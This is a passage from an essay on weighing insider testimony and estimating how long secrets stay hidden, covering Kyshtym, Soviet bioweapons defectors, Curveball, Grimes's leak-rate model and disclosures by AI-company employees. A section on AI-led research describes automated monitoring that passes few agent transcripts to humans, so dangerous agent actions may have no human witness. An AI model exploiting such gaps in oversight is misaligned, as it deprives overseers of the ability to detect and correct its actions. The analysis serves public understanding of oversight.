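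Medvedev had never worked at the site. In 1958 a former professor invited him to join a secret laboratory studying the contaminated region, and he refused because he would not have been allowed to publish. He therefore knew something serious had happened, and he knew colleagues who had taken such jobs, but his account of the explosion was second-hand.

Soviet records released later show that Medvedev had the wrong year, named the wrong town and wrongly thought the waste was in shallow burial grounds. Understanding Society's *Soviet nuclear disasters* (2019) summarises a study based on those records. The explosion took place on 29 September 1957 at Mayak, a plutonium plant near the town of Kyshtym. A waste tank's cooling failed, the water boiled away, and the dried waste heated to about 350°C and blew up.

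A second émigré soon supported him. Lev Tumerman, a Soviet scientist who had moved to Israel, wrote to the *Jerusalem Post* about driving between Chelyabinsk and Sverdlovsk around 1960. A sign told drivers not to stop for the next 20 or 30 kilometres, and he saw no villages or herds, only the chimneys of destroyed houses. Soran and Stillman (1982), in *An Analysis of the Alleged Kyshtym Disaster*, quote a letter in which he separated what he saw from what local people told him. The locals said that a military nuclear plant had exploded and that perhaps hundreds of people were killed or injured. He believed them, but added that nobody knew what kind of explosion it was.

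### The evidence in Soviet journals

Medvedev set out to prove his story using published Soviet science. He reasoned that biologists would have used the contaminated land for research, so he looked for papers by the colleagues who had gone to work there. Their names had disappeared from the journals and returned only in the late 1960s, when censorship eased. They published studies of radioactive lakes, plants and animals, which they described as experiments in unnamed places. The species they listed helped him work out the region. One supposed experiment had killed whole stands of mature trees, which no responsible scientist would have done on purpose.

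Scientists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, repeated the search and found at least 115 papers. Stanley Auerbach, one of the scientists, explained the results to American regulators in May 1979. *Another Perspective of the 1958 Soviet Nuclear Accident* (1979) is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's transcript of that meeting. Three contaminated lakes, with areas from 4.5 to about 20 square kilometres, kept reappearing in the papers. Soviet researchers had also collected 21 contaminated deer. Because deer range widely and these were presumably a sample from a larger herd, the contaminated area had to be big. Levels of strontium-90, a long-lived radioactive substance made in reactors, were close to toxic in places.

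One finding did not fit Medvedev's explanation. Reactor waste normally contains similar amounts of strontium-90 and caesium-137, but the papers reported over 100 times as much strontium. Auerbach told the regulators that a store of old waste would not have that ratio. The Soviet records later showed that the ratio was so high because the plant had extracted caesium from the waste before storing it.

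Trabalka, Eyman and Auerbach noted in *Analysis of the 1957-58 Soviet Nuclear Accident* (1979) that both émigrés had heard about the explosion from other people. By 1980 the three scientists accepted that an explosion had occurred. The Christian Science Monitor's *USSR nuclear accident 'confirmed'* reports their conclusion that a chemical explosion of military waste was the most likely cause, and that the contaminated area could exceed 1,000 square kilometres.

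Scientists at Oak Ridge had read the same kind of papers as Medvedev, so they could have repeated his mistakes. But they had also compared maps, which did not depend on Medvedev or on the biologists. Time's *A Mysterious Wasteland* reports that about 30 small towns had vanished from Soviet maps of the region, and that somebody had built canals, presumably to carry water around a contaminated valley.

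Other American scientists still disagreed. Stratton and colleagues suggested in *Science* in 1979 that the radioactivity was fallout from weapons tests more than 1,000 miles to the north. They found it hard to believe that only one person would have discussed such a disaster in over 20 years. Soran and Stillman, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, accepted that the land was contaminated but blamed years of careless practice. They thought the plant had released radioactive cooling water into the Techa River, acid smoke had killed the vegetation, and the authorities had cleared the villages because of the pollution.

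They were partly right. Thomas Rabl, writing for the Environment & Society Portal in 2012, says the plant dumped waste in the river from 1949 to 1952 and that people downstream fell ill with radiation sickness. Los Alamos had used this disaster to argue against a second Soviet disaster, which also happened.

Rabl also says that by 1960 the CIA had a clear picture of the explosion from informants and aerial photographs, and kept quiet to protect the image of the nuclear industry. That motive is harder to establish than the fact that the CIA kept quiet. The Soviet government admitted the accident in June 1989. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Acknowledge 1957 Accident*, officials said they had evacuated more than 10,000 people and that nobody had been hurt.

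There is still no good evidence for the hundreds of deaths Medvedev reported. *Search of the Russian scientific literature* found no sign of mass casualties in Soviet medical journals, although censors might have removed the evidence. A report for the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, part of the Pentagon, says there were no immediate casualties. The later study described in Understanding Society attributed 27 of 1,426 cancers among exposed people to the accident.

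Medvedev had been right about Kyshtym, but he was partly wrong about Sverdlovsk. In *Russian germ warfare fiasco*, Medvedev (1980) argued that nobody had published evidence linking the anthrax outbreak to a weapon. He noticed that stories in several Western publications all came from one émigré magazine in Frankfurt, so they did not confirm one another. But he also argued that inhaled anthrax kills within days and so could not explain a month-long epidemic, a claim that Meselson's fieldwork later disproved.

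### What Alibek managed and what he had heard

Alibek knew much more at first hand than Medvedev did. He worked for Biopreparat for 17 years and developed a way to make anthrax on an industrial scale, according to 21stC's *The demon in the freezer*. Pasechnik's testimony, Yeltsin's admission and the foreign inspections support the core of Alibek's account. Leitenberg (2005), *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat*, questions many official warnings about germ attacks, yet its foreword calls the Soviet programme the largest the world had seen.

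Philip Russell, a retired army general and doctor who worked on smallpox for the Bush administration, thought Alibek had solid first-hand knowledge of anthrax production. But he told the Los Angeles Times for its article *Selling the threat of bioterrorism* that Alibek seemed "more fanciful than precise" on other subjects. For example, Alibek had said that Soviet scientists put Ebola genes into the smallpox virus. When officials questioned him, he turned out to have no direct knowledge of this. Alibek replied that he had based these comments on Russian scientific articles, a respectable source but one that any specialist who read Russian could have used.

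Some of Alibek's claims were inferences. Charles Bailey, a friend and former colleague who had followed his debriefings for American intelligence, said Alibek thought every country with anthrax also had smallpox, including Iraq, Iran and North Korea. Running Soviet factories gave him no special knowledge of what those countries had. In his memoir he also concluded that the Soviet army had used tularaemia, a bacterial disease, against German troops at Stalingrad, a battle fought before he was born.

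Alibek's statements on Iraq were the most consequential. In October 2001 he told a House subcommittee that Russian weapons experts had moved to Iraq, and that attempts to destroy Iraq's biological weapons had probably failed. In March 2003, as the war began, he said there was "no doubt in my mind" that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction. Iraq had made biological weapons before 1991, so the suspicion had some basis, but searchers found none after the invasion. Alibek stood by his view in 2007, saying he had spoken to people who had visited Iraqi sites and were sure of an offensive programme. "We need to look for the traces," he said. Russell doubted that anybody could have hidden the weapons from so many searchers for so long.

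Alibek's account of Russia changed too. In 2000 he said that four military sites were still active. In 2005 a Russian news agency reported that he said the Russians had stopped all work on biological weapons by the early 1990s. He had left in 1992, so he could not have seen what happened afterwards. When reporters asked, Bailey said the inconsistency "definitely" made him reconsider Alibek's earlier statements about threats around the world.

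By then Alibek had a financial interest in the subject. By his own count, he had won about $28 million in federal grants and contracts for himself or organisations that hired him. He planned a drug factory in Ukraine that would sell to the American emergency stockpile, and a company sold immune-system pills under his name. In 2003 his university announced research he had helped to lead, which suggested that smallpox vaccination might protect against HIV. Two leading medical journals rejected the findings.

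Alibek said his aim had been scientific, to raise awareness of the danger. He attributed criticism of the HIV research to professional jealousy and said he had not made the decision to announce it alone. He also said he was not paid for sales of the pills, though an aide to the company's chief executive said he was.

This is a reason to be careful with Alibek's later warnings, which were harder to check and could increase demand for products he hoped to sell. It does not discredit what he told American officials about his own work in 1992, before he had any of these contracts. Specialists did not reject all his later warnings. Smithson accepted many of his conclusions in 1999, though she thought a chemical attack more likely than a biological one. Thomas Monath, who led a group advising the CIA on germ attacks, said that concern about smallpox in particular "was driven by Alibek".

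### Curveball's mobile laboratories

Curveball was Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, a chemical engineer who sought asylum in Germany in 1999. He told German intelligence that he had helped build truck-mounted plants for making biological weapons, and that an accident at one had killed 12 people in 1998. The plants did not exist, but in October 2002 American agencies told Congress with high confidence that Iraq had mobile plants. In February 2003 Colin Powell, the secretary of state, described Curveball to the United Nations Security Council as an eyewitness.

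A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb examined the mistake in its 2005 report. German officials had refused to let American analysts question Curveball, saying he disliked Americans and spoke no English. They sent the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) nearly 100 reports on what he said, which American analysts read in translation. The DIA passed these on without checking whether he was telling the truth, and the analysts relied on them anyway. Only one American official met him before the war, in May 2000, and noticed that he seemed to have a hangover and that he spoke English.

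Almost all the detail in the story came from Curveball, but Powell also cited three other sources, which made it look well confirmed. One was an Iraqi major whom the DIA had declared a fabricator in May 2002. Nobody connected that warning to the major's earlier report, so the report stayed in the evidence. Another source later withdrew his claim. When one CIA analyst argued that she had confirmed parts of Curveball's account on the internet, a colleague answered that Curveball could have found them there too.

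Analysts also explained away evidence against him. He said trucks drove through a particular site, but satellite pictures showed a wall in the way. Some analysts supposed the wall was temporary or that Iraq had built it to deceive them. The American who had met him raised doubts by email shortly before Powell's speech. A CIA manager replied that the war would happen whatever Curveball had or hadn't said.

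Tyler Drumheller, who ran the CIA's European operations, said a German officer had told him in autumn 2002 that Curveball might be a fabricator. Drumheller said he had warned the agency's leaders, but its director, George Tenet, and his deputy denied receiving such a warning. The commission found many doubts about Curveball at lower levels of the agency, but it is unclear how far up they went.

In May 2003, after the invasion, the CIA announced that it had found two trailers that seemed to match Curveball's description. Later investigators concluded that they were for making hydrogen to fill weather balloons. Investigators in Iraq also learned that Curveball had lost his job in 1995, the year he said the work started, and had been abroad at the time of the supposed accident. The CIA first questioned him in March 2004 and withdrew his reports two months later. In 2011 he told the *Guardian*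 that he had lied to help bring down Saddam Hussein.

### How to judge an insider's account

The most useful question to ask about any statement is how the person knows it. Tumerman explained how he knew without much prompting. The answer can change from one sentence to the next, so labeling a witness reliable or unreliable as a whole is a mistake. Alibek, for example, was credible about anthrax factories but much less so about Iraq.

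Checkable details help only if somebody checks them. Curveball supplied many, which probably made him more convincing. By contrast, readers could soon check many of the dates and defects in the anonymous comment about Boeing's missing bolts against investigators' findings.

Errors about known facts matter more when the witness claims to have been present. Medvedev was repeating what others had said, so a wrong year was a poor reason to reject the whole story. Curveball claimed to have worked at the site with the wall, so he should have known the wall was there.

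Independent confirmation is the strongest test, but people often count the same source twice. Suppose an analyst thinks the odds are 50 to 1 against a story, and a report of it is six times as likely if the story is true as if it is false. One report raises the story's probability from about 2% to 11%. Three independent reports raise it to about 81%, but three reports that all go back to one person leave it at 11%.

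A source's motive is a weaker guide to whether testimony is true. Curveball wanted asylum and the overthrow of Saddam Hussein, but Pasechnik and Alibek also needed a foreign government to take them in, and both told the truth about Biopreparat. The people who receive testimony have motives too. Hill spoke for an industry that stood to lose from reports of a nuclear waste explosion, and Curveball's reports reached officials who were preparing for war.

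### When the documents are false

Documents can be as unreliable as testimony. The American and British case against Iraq also included a claim that Iraq had sought uranium from Niger. Papers that seemed to record a sale had reached the United States in 2002. In March 2003 the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear inspectors, announced that the papers were forgeries. One letter, dated October 2000, bore the signature of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989. The inspectors found such errors quickly, using public information.

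Artificial intelligence has made forgery easier. In January 2026 someone claiming to be a software developer at a food-delivery company posted a confession on Reddit. The writer said the company gave drivers a "desperation score" and offered worse-paid work to those most in need. The post drew more than 80,000 upvotes. It was plausible partly because DoorDash had agreed a year earlier to pay nearly $17 million over claims that it had used tips to cover drivers' basic pay.

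Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter *Platformer*, asked the poster for proof. The poster sent him a photograph of an Uber Eats staff badge and an 18-page technical paper describing the scoring system, apparently from inside Uber. Newton checked the photograph with Gemini, Google's AI system, which found an invisible watermark that Google adds to images made with its own AI tools. According to *The Verge*, Uber also said that its staff badges carry the name Uber, not Uber Eats. Newton concluded that the paper was AI-generated too, and reported the story as a hoax.

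The watermark was lucky, because a forger who used another company's software might have left none. It proved only that the badge was fake, though a source who forges a badge no longer deserves to be trusted about the rest. Uber and DoorDash had denied the accusations, but a guilty company would probably have done the same.

Newton wrote that he would once have found such a paper highly credible, largely because it would have taken so long to produce. Recipients can no longer rely on that effort as a sign that a document is genuine. Haugen's files were easier to trust because Facebook did not dispute their authenticity. An insider whose employer denies everything now needs other confirmation, such as a colleague willing to talk or a record held outside the company. Getting it may require revealing the insider's identity to more people.

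## How likely it is that someone who knows will speak

A simple formula helps to estimate how long a group of insiders will stay silent.

Suppose N people know a secret and each has the same leak rate, p, the chance of disclosing it within a year. Each person stays silent for a year with probability 1 − p. If they all decide independently, the chance that everyone stays silent for t years is (1 − p)^(Nt), so the chance of at least one disclosure is 1 − (1 − p)^(Nt).

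| Leak rate | 50 people, 1 year | 20 people, 1 year | 50 people, 10 years | 20 people, 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5% | 2% | 39% | 18% |
| 0.01 | 39% | 18% | 99% | 87% |

If 50 people know the secret and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it in a given year, there is about a 5% chance that it comes out that year. If each person's chance is one in a hundred, the figure rises to about 39%. With only 20 people, these figures fall to 2% and 18%.

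A smaller group mostly delays disclosure. If N people know a secret and each has a probability p of leaking it in a given year, the average wait for the first leak is about 1/(Np) years. At the lower leak rate, that is about 20 years for 50 people and about 50 years for 20 people.

### Grimes's estimate from three exposed secrets

A realistic leak rate is hard to find. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) estimates one from three real secrets that insiders exposed, then uses it to work out whether thousands of people could have hidden something like a faked moon landing.

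The first case was the NSA's Prism programme, which Snowden revealed. The second was the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service watched Black men with syphilis and withheld penicillin after doctors knew it would cure them. The third was bad forensic science at the FBI, where at least 26 of 28 hair analysts had given misleading testimony.

For each secret, Grimes took the largest number of people who might have known and the number of years until it came out. He assumed the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by then, and calculated the lowest leak rate consistent with that assumption.

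| Secret | People counted | Years | Leak rate, per million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prism | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 |

He then used the lowest figure, about 4 in a million, to favour the conspirators. Even so, a group of about 1,257 people would have a 5% chance of exposure within ten years. A moon hoax involving all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak would have a 95% chance of exposure within about 3.7 years.

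That last figure partly reflects how Grimes built his model. He used the chance that anyone in the group leaks in a given year as the yearly rate of exposure. That rate can't go above one, so no secret in his model can reach a 95% chance of exposure in under three years, however many people know it. The simple formula gives about 1.8 years for the moon hoax. For small groups the two methods give nearly the same results.

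Three days after the paper appeared, a reader, nmrqip (2016), pointed out a different problem in a comment on the journal's website, *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*. For groups that shrink as members die, Grimes had applied the leak rate of the final, smallest group to the whole period. In his graphs, the chance that a secret had already come out therefore fell over time, which is impossible.

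Grimes fixed this in *Correction* (2016) by adding up the risk over the years as the group changes. With this correction, the chance of exposure within ten years exceeds 5% for groups larger than about 1,328 people, if the conspirators are 40 years old on average and nobody joins later. The error did not affect his results for groups of constant size, including the moon hoax figure above.

Another commenter, Martin Robbins, objected that nobody could get a general leak rate from three cases when the rate in one was over 50 times the rates in the others. The paper's editor, Chris Bauch, answered that three estimates were better than none and that Grimes had used the lowest. Both points are fair, but Grimes reused the same estimate five years later in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021) without adding any cases.

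The way Grimes counted people matters more than the error in his equation. His figure for Prism was the NSA's entire staff, though he accepted that far fewer would have known about the programme. That figure may also leave out contractors such as Snowden. For Tuskegee he used the present-day number of officers in the whole Public Health Service. If only 50 of the 500 people he counted at the FBI understood what was wrong, the leak rate there would be ten times higher, or about 1 in 400.

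Grimes overcounted on purpose, because a larger group implies a lower leak rate for each member. But this makes his figure a rate per employee, so it is a mistake to apply it to a small group whose members all know the secret. For 50 such people, a yearly rate of 4 in a million each gives a 0.02% chance of disclosure a year, which would make almost any secret held by a small group look safe.

### A rough check from Biopreparat

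The Soviet germ-weapons organisation Biopreparat gives a similar rate. Urban reports that it had 25,000 employees in the 1980s. If it had that many for about 15 years before Pasechnik defected in 1989, it produced one senior defector in 375,000 person-years, or roughly 3 per million employees a year.

This is close to Grimes's estimate, but it is very crude and uses the same method of counting everyone on the payroll. Biopreparat did not start with 25,000 people. Pasechnik was offered the job of running his institute in 1975 and spent years fighting for staff, equipment and property, so the institute's real work began only in 1980. If Biopreparat grew steadily from zero to full size, the person-years would halve and the leak rate would double.

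Many of the staff also did not know what the work was for. If only one in ten knew, the leak rate among those who knew would be ten times higher, or nearly 30 in a million. But Pasechnik believed that many high-ranking officials must have known the purpose, and the count of 25,000 leaves out any who worked elsewhere.

Leaving the Soviet Union was also nearly impossible for most of these people. Pasechnik could travel abroad for work, but few of his staff would have had that chance. The estimate therefore depends on how many people could leave as well as how many wanted to. Pasechnik recalled some colleagues who saw no reason to give up well-paid work.

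Even if the head count were exact, one defection would be very little evidence for estimating the rate. The usual 95% range would run from under 0.1 to about 15 in a million.

### Where the formula goes wrong

People who know the same secret do not decide independently whether to speak, because they usually have the same employer and face the same punishments. Suppose that half of all organisations frighten their staff so badly that nobody ever talks, and that each person in the other half has a 2% leak rate. The average is still 1%, as in the second row of the first table. But the chance that someone in a group of 50 discloses the secret within ten years falls from 99% to about 50%, and a larger group would barely raise it, because nobody in the frightened half ever speaks.

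Conditions can also change for everyone at once. Biopreparat had no senior defector for some 15 years, until Pasechnik defected. Alibek reached the United States within about three years, after the breakup of the Soviet Union had made it easier to leave.

One disclosure can also make others more or less likely. More Boeing whistleblowers approached the Senate after Sam Salehpour spoke out. But Manning's prison sentence may well have deterred others, and Facebook's restrictions after Haugen's leak left fewer people able to repeat it. Grimes acknowledged that his model ignored such interactions and suggested that researchers could simulate individual conspirators instead.

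Grimes also assumed that a single leak is enough to expose a secret, but in his own cases it often wasn't. Frederic Whitehurst, who exposed problems at the FBI's laboratory, wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors before the public found out. People had raised ethical questions about the Tuskegee study in the mid-1960s, but Peter Buxtun's disclosure did not draw wide attention until 1972. The study was hardly secret even before then, since the doctors running it had published papers about it in medical journals.

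The leak rate should therefore count only disclosures that somebody believes and acts on. If one in four disclosures is believed and acted on, the chance that a harm known to 50 people is exposed in a given year, with a 1% annual leak rate per person, falls from 39% to about 12%.

The leak rate also varies from secret to secret. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* describes the philosopher Charles Pigden's idea of "defectibility". A conspiracy is defectible if its members would lose little and gain a lot by leaving, and if nobody has defected from such a conspiracy, that is a reason to doubt that it exists. The paper adds that Snowden had a lot to lose but even more to gain. That explanation is a little too easy, because it could be given for anyone who speaks. To predict a disclosure, we would have to estimate beforehand what the person stood to gain.

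The most serious problem with Grimes's method is that he could study only secrets that had come out. The counts of corporate fraud have the same problem. Suppose there are 100 secrets, each known to 1,000 people with a leak rate of 10 in a million. Each secret then has about a 1% chance of coming out in any year, so about 10 of them will come out within ten years, after lasting about five years on average. A researcher who applied Grimes's method to those 10 would estimate a leak rate of about 150 in a million, 15 times the true rate.

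Grimes accepted that this might make his estimate too high, but thought that overcounting the people involved more than made up for it. He noted that even fairly small conspiracies such as Watergate had come out quickly. But Watergate is also an exposed secret, so it has the same bias. Nobody knows whether overcounting people lowers the estimate more than ignoring surviving secrets raises it.

### Splitting up the information

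An organisation can reduce the number of people who know about a harm without dismissing anyone, by giving each person only part of the information. Suppose 1,000 people work on a project, all of them know that it is illegal, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of disclosing it in a given year. The chance of a disclosure within a year is then about 63%. If only 20 managers know how the parts fit together, the chance is about 2%.

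Grimes agreed that only people who know enough to expose a secret should count. He thought real conspiracies last mainly because few people know about them, and less because their members are unusually loyal. But he doubted that having so few insiders could protect a scientific fraud, since other scientists would examine the data and notice something wrong.

Splitting up information may also lower the leak rate, because managers can choose the most loyal people, or those with the most to lose, for the group that knows everything. But people outside that group may still work out the secret, as Pasechnik did from the documents he received. Telling staff very little also makes it harder to coordinate their work and catch mistakes, which limits how much an organisation can withhold from them.

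### When AI systems do the research

If AI systems take over work that employees used to do, fewer people may learn what a developer is doing, even if nobody is trying to hide it. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development. That figure was for August, up from less than 1% in February.

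Anthropic used a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy with no human in the loop. On this scale, Claude "leads" a task if it can complete most of it from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. One level below, it "collaborates", doing large parts of the work under close human direction. Over 90% of Anthropic's research and development was at one of these two levels, and none of the work the company measured was fully autonomous.

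According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company based the ratings on internal records, including Slack messages. Outsiders have little to compare them with. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, says evidence on the subject depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

The 26% is a share of work, so it doesn't mean 26% fewer people know about each project. Every task that Claude leads still has a human supervisor, but a supervisor who reads a summary may know much less than the engineers who once would have done the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. Unless people now review code much faster, fewer of them will have looked closely at any given piece.

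The number could fall much further. The Decoder, a news site about AI, reports that Anthropic has described a future in which a company of 100 people does the work of 10,000 or more. If 1% of the staff learn of an incident, 100 people know about it in the larger company and one in the smaller. If each person who knows has a one in a hundred chance of disclosing it within a year, the chance that at least one does so drops from 63% to 1%. News probably travels more easily in a small company, but even if 20 of the 100 employees heard about the incident, the chance would be only 18%.

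Some events may have no human witness. Raj reports that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any given time in August. Automated monitoring flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts of their work a week for further review, and passed about 50 of the most serious cases to people. If nobody reads the transcript of a dangerous action, then N, the number of people who know about it, is zero, and nobody can leak it, however high the leak rate. The company doesn't know about the event either, so it isn't hiding it. But an insider who looks for the event later will find a written record in the transcript.

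Bringing in outsiders would raise N again. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to its employees'. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the company's chief executive, Amodei (2026), says this work has begun.

A few evaluators could make a large difference if they are much more likely than employees to speak. Suppose 20 employees know of an incident and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of disclosing it within a year. Adding five evaluators who each have a 10% chance would raise the chance that someone discloses it in that year from 2% to about 42%. This works only if the evaluators learn of the incident and their contracts let them report it.

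## What employees of AI developers have disclosed

Many of the AI employees who have spoken in public said where they thought the technology was heading but revealed no secrets, so they do not count towards a leak rate. Others disclosed specific information that a company had kept secret. News reports tend to call both groups whistleblowers, which makes it hard to judge how much the public has learned from them.

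Disclosures since 2023 fall into four groups: warnings about where AI is going, secret contract terms, failures to follow safety procedures, and concealed incidents. The table covers eleven of the most prominent disclosures.

| Date | Source and subject | Kind | Evidence offered | Company's reply | Confirmed later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Daniel Kokotajlo and others, on OpenAI's exit agreements | Contract terms | His own refusal to sign; leaked contracts | OpenAI apologised and dropped the terms | Yes, by OpenAI |
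| June 2024 | Thirteen current and former staff, on the risks of AI | Warning | Their experience of the companies | OpenAI said it was proud of its safety record | No |
| June 2024 | Kokotajlo, on a test of GPT-4 in India | Failed procedure | What he had heard at OpenAI | Microsoft denied it, then admitted it | Yes, by Microsoft |
| July 2024 | Unnamed sources, on a breach of OpenAI's staff forum | Concealed incident | Their accounts | OpenAI said it had fixed the fault | Yes, by OpenAI |
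| July 2024 | OpenAI staff, on rushed tests of GPT-4o | Failed procedure | Their accounts | OpenAI said it had a fallback plan | Only that time was short |
| September 2024 | William Saunders, to the US Senate | Warning | His experience at OpenAI | Not known | No |
| January 2025 | Steven Adler, on the race to build advanced AI | Warning | His opinion | Not known | No |
| August 2025 | A leaked Meta rulebook for chatbots | Concealed incident | The document | Meta removed the passages | Yes, by Meta |
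| April 2026 | Four people, on computing promised to an OpenAI safety team | Failed procedure | Their accounts | OpenAI disputes part of it | No |
| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon, on Anthropic and OpenAI | Warning | His experience at both | No immediate reply | No |
| November 2026 | More than two dozen sources, on unreleased models | Warning | Unnamed accounts of internal tests | Both companies said safety might slow them down | No |

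Three of the eleven disclosures revealed a specific hidden event: the test in India, the breach and the rushed tests of GPT-4o. Three more revealed a lasting practice. One of these, Meta's rulebook, fits none of the four kinds well but is closest to a concealed incident, because parents didn't know what Meta allowed its chatbots to do. The other five mostly gave opinions or forecasts.

Companies have confirmed four of the six specific claims and part of a fifth. Nobody has confirmed the central claim of any of the warnings, mainly because the warnings are about the future. A claim is more likely to become famous if the company admits it, so the share confirmed among all employees' claims is probably lower.

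### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 to forecast the progress of AI, and resigned in April 2024. The company asked people who left to sign an agreement, which Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, had seen and described (quoted in Willison, 2024). The agreement forbade them to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that it existed. Anyone who broke it or refused to sign could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned.

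Kokotajlo refused. He put his equity at about $1.7 million, according to Roose (2024) in the *New York Times*. On 11 May he confirmed his refusal in a comment on LessWrong, a web forum, and said the equity was about 85% of his family's net worth. Piper's article appeared six days later. He was free to criticise OpenAI, but a confidentiality agreement from when he joined still barred him from revealing its secrets.

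OpenAI had kept the terms of its exit agreements quiet for years. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study from a group that supports AI whistleblowers, traces the threat to employees' equity back to 2017 and cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed. Those who signed could not warn colleagues who left later, and the terms became public through someone who had not signed.

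Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised the day after the article appeared. In a post reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he "did not know this was happening". OpenAI told former staff that they would keep their equity whether or not they had signed. It also dropped the non-disparagement clause and released most former staff from it.

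Vox then obtained documents that raised doubts about the apology. One letter told a departing employee to sign within 60 days to keep the equity. Jason Kwon, now OpenAI's chief strategy officer, had signed it, according to the extract in mhlakhani (2024). Business Insider reports that in April 2023 Altman himself signed papers for the holding company that managed staff equity, and that these gave OpenAI wide powers over that equity. His signature doesn't prove that he had read or remembered those passages. Fortune (2025) reports that twelve former employees asked in April 2025 to submit a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. One, Todor Markov, accused Altman of lying to staff about how much he had known.

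OpenAI whistleblowers also complained to the SEC in July 2024. A letter to Altman from Senator Warren's office (2024) lists their allegations, including that staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. They also alleged that staff had to give up any whistleblower reward. The SEC has not said publicly whether it acted. Anthropic had also put non-disparagement terms in its standard severance agreements. One of its founders said in July 2024 that the company had begun removing them in June and would not enforce the old ones.

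The contract is excellent evidence of its own terms, which OpenAI could hardly dispute, but it can't show that the people who signed it knew of anything dangerous. Before May 2024, someone might have taken the lack of complaints from former OpenAI staff as a sign that little was wrong. After the Vox article, their silence was much weaker evidence of that, because many of them had millions of dollars at stake.

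### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve others published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). Eleven of the signatories worked or had worked at OpenAI, and two at Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including four who still worked at OpenAI. The well-known AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

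The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems and have only weak duties to share it. They thought whistleblower law was little help because it mostly protects people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried them involved nothing illegal. They asked companies to accept four principles.

1. Companies would not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by holding back equity.
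2. They would provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body.
3. They would let staff discuss risks publicly, provided that staff protected trade secrets.
4. They would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

The fourth principle is the hardest for a company to accept because it excuses some leaking. The signatories limited it by agreeing that staff should first try a company's anonymous process once an adequate one existed. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and already had an anonymous hotline. Google declined to comment.

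Some readers thought the letter revealed little. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) predicted that anyone hoping for startling allegations would "likely leave disappointed". It found one specific complaint in the accompanying *New York Times* article, about a Microsoft test in India, and noted that Microsoft denied it. It also criticized people who sign such letters for seldom connecting their fears to their companies' products and decisions.

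The newsletter acknowledged that confidentiality agreements might explain the lack of detail, but an outsider can't tell whether someone is forbidden to give details or has none.

Kokotajlo told Roose that he saw a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence, a system that can do anything a human can, by 2027, and a 70% chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity. People will soon be able to check the first forecast, though they may disagree about which systems qualify, but nobody can check the second in time for the answer to be useful. He was prepared to lose most of his wealth to keep his right to speak, which is good evidence that he was sincere, though he could still be wrong about the future despite his inside knowledge.

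William Saunders, another signatory, had left OpenAI in February 2024 after three years. In September he told a US Senate subcommittee that AI companies were rushing to build advanced AI without knowing how to make it safe, and he asked for stronger oversight and protection for whistleblowers. He also said that, for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's security would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4.

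That part of his testimony concerned the past, so OpenAI's security records could confirm or refute it. Senators had to take his word for it unless they could obtain those records. He described a weakness but did not claim that anyone had used it to steal a model.

Steven Adler, a safety researcher, announced in January 2025 that he had left OpenAI and called the race towards general AI a "very risky gamble" (Nolan, 2025, *Another OpenAI researcher quits*). His post is evidence that one more well-placed person was worried, but it described no event that investigators could look into.

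### Skipped and rushed safety checks

OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint "deployment safety board" to review new models for major risks before release. Kokotajlo told Roose that in 2022 Microsoft had tested a new version of Bing in India without the board's approval, and that some OpenAI staff believed it contained the then unreleased GPT-4. He knew this second-hand, from what he had heard inside OpenAI. Microsoft initially denied the claim about India but did not stand by its denial.

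Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, at first said that the Indian tests had used no OpenAI model. After the article appeared, he admitted that Bing had "mixed in results from an early version" of what became GPT-4. He added that the safety board had not reviewed the tests beforehand, though it approved them later. His statements confirmed the one specific complaint that Platformer had found.

Outsiders had already discovered part of the story. Fortune (2023) reported that in February 2023, soon after Microsoft launched its new Bing chatbot in the United States, data specialist Ben Schmidt noticed a complaint on a Microsoft website. The complaint, apparently posted the previous November, described the same strange behaviour that was now alarming American users. Schmidt concluded that Microsoft had tested the chatbot in India and Indonesia first. Semafor criticised Microsoft for not disclosing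 the Indian test at the start.

The public could learn from a customer's complaint that there had been a test and that the chatbot had behaved badly. But no customer could have known that a safety board existed or that Microsoft had not consulted it, and it took an insider to disclose this about 16 months later.

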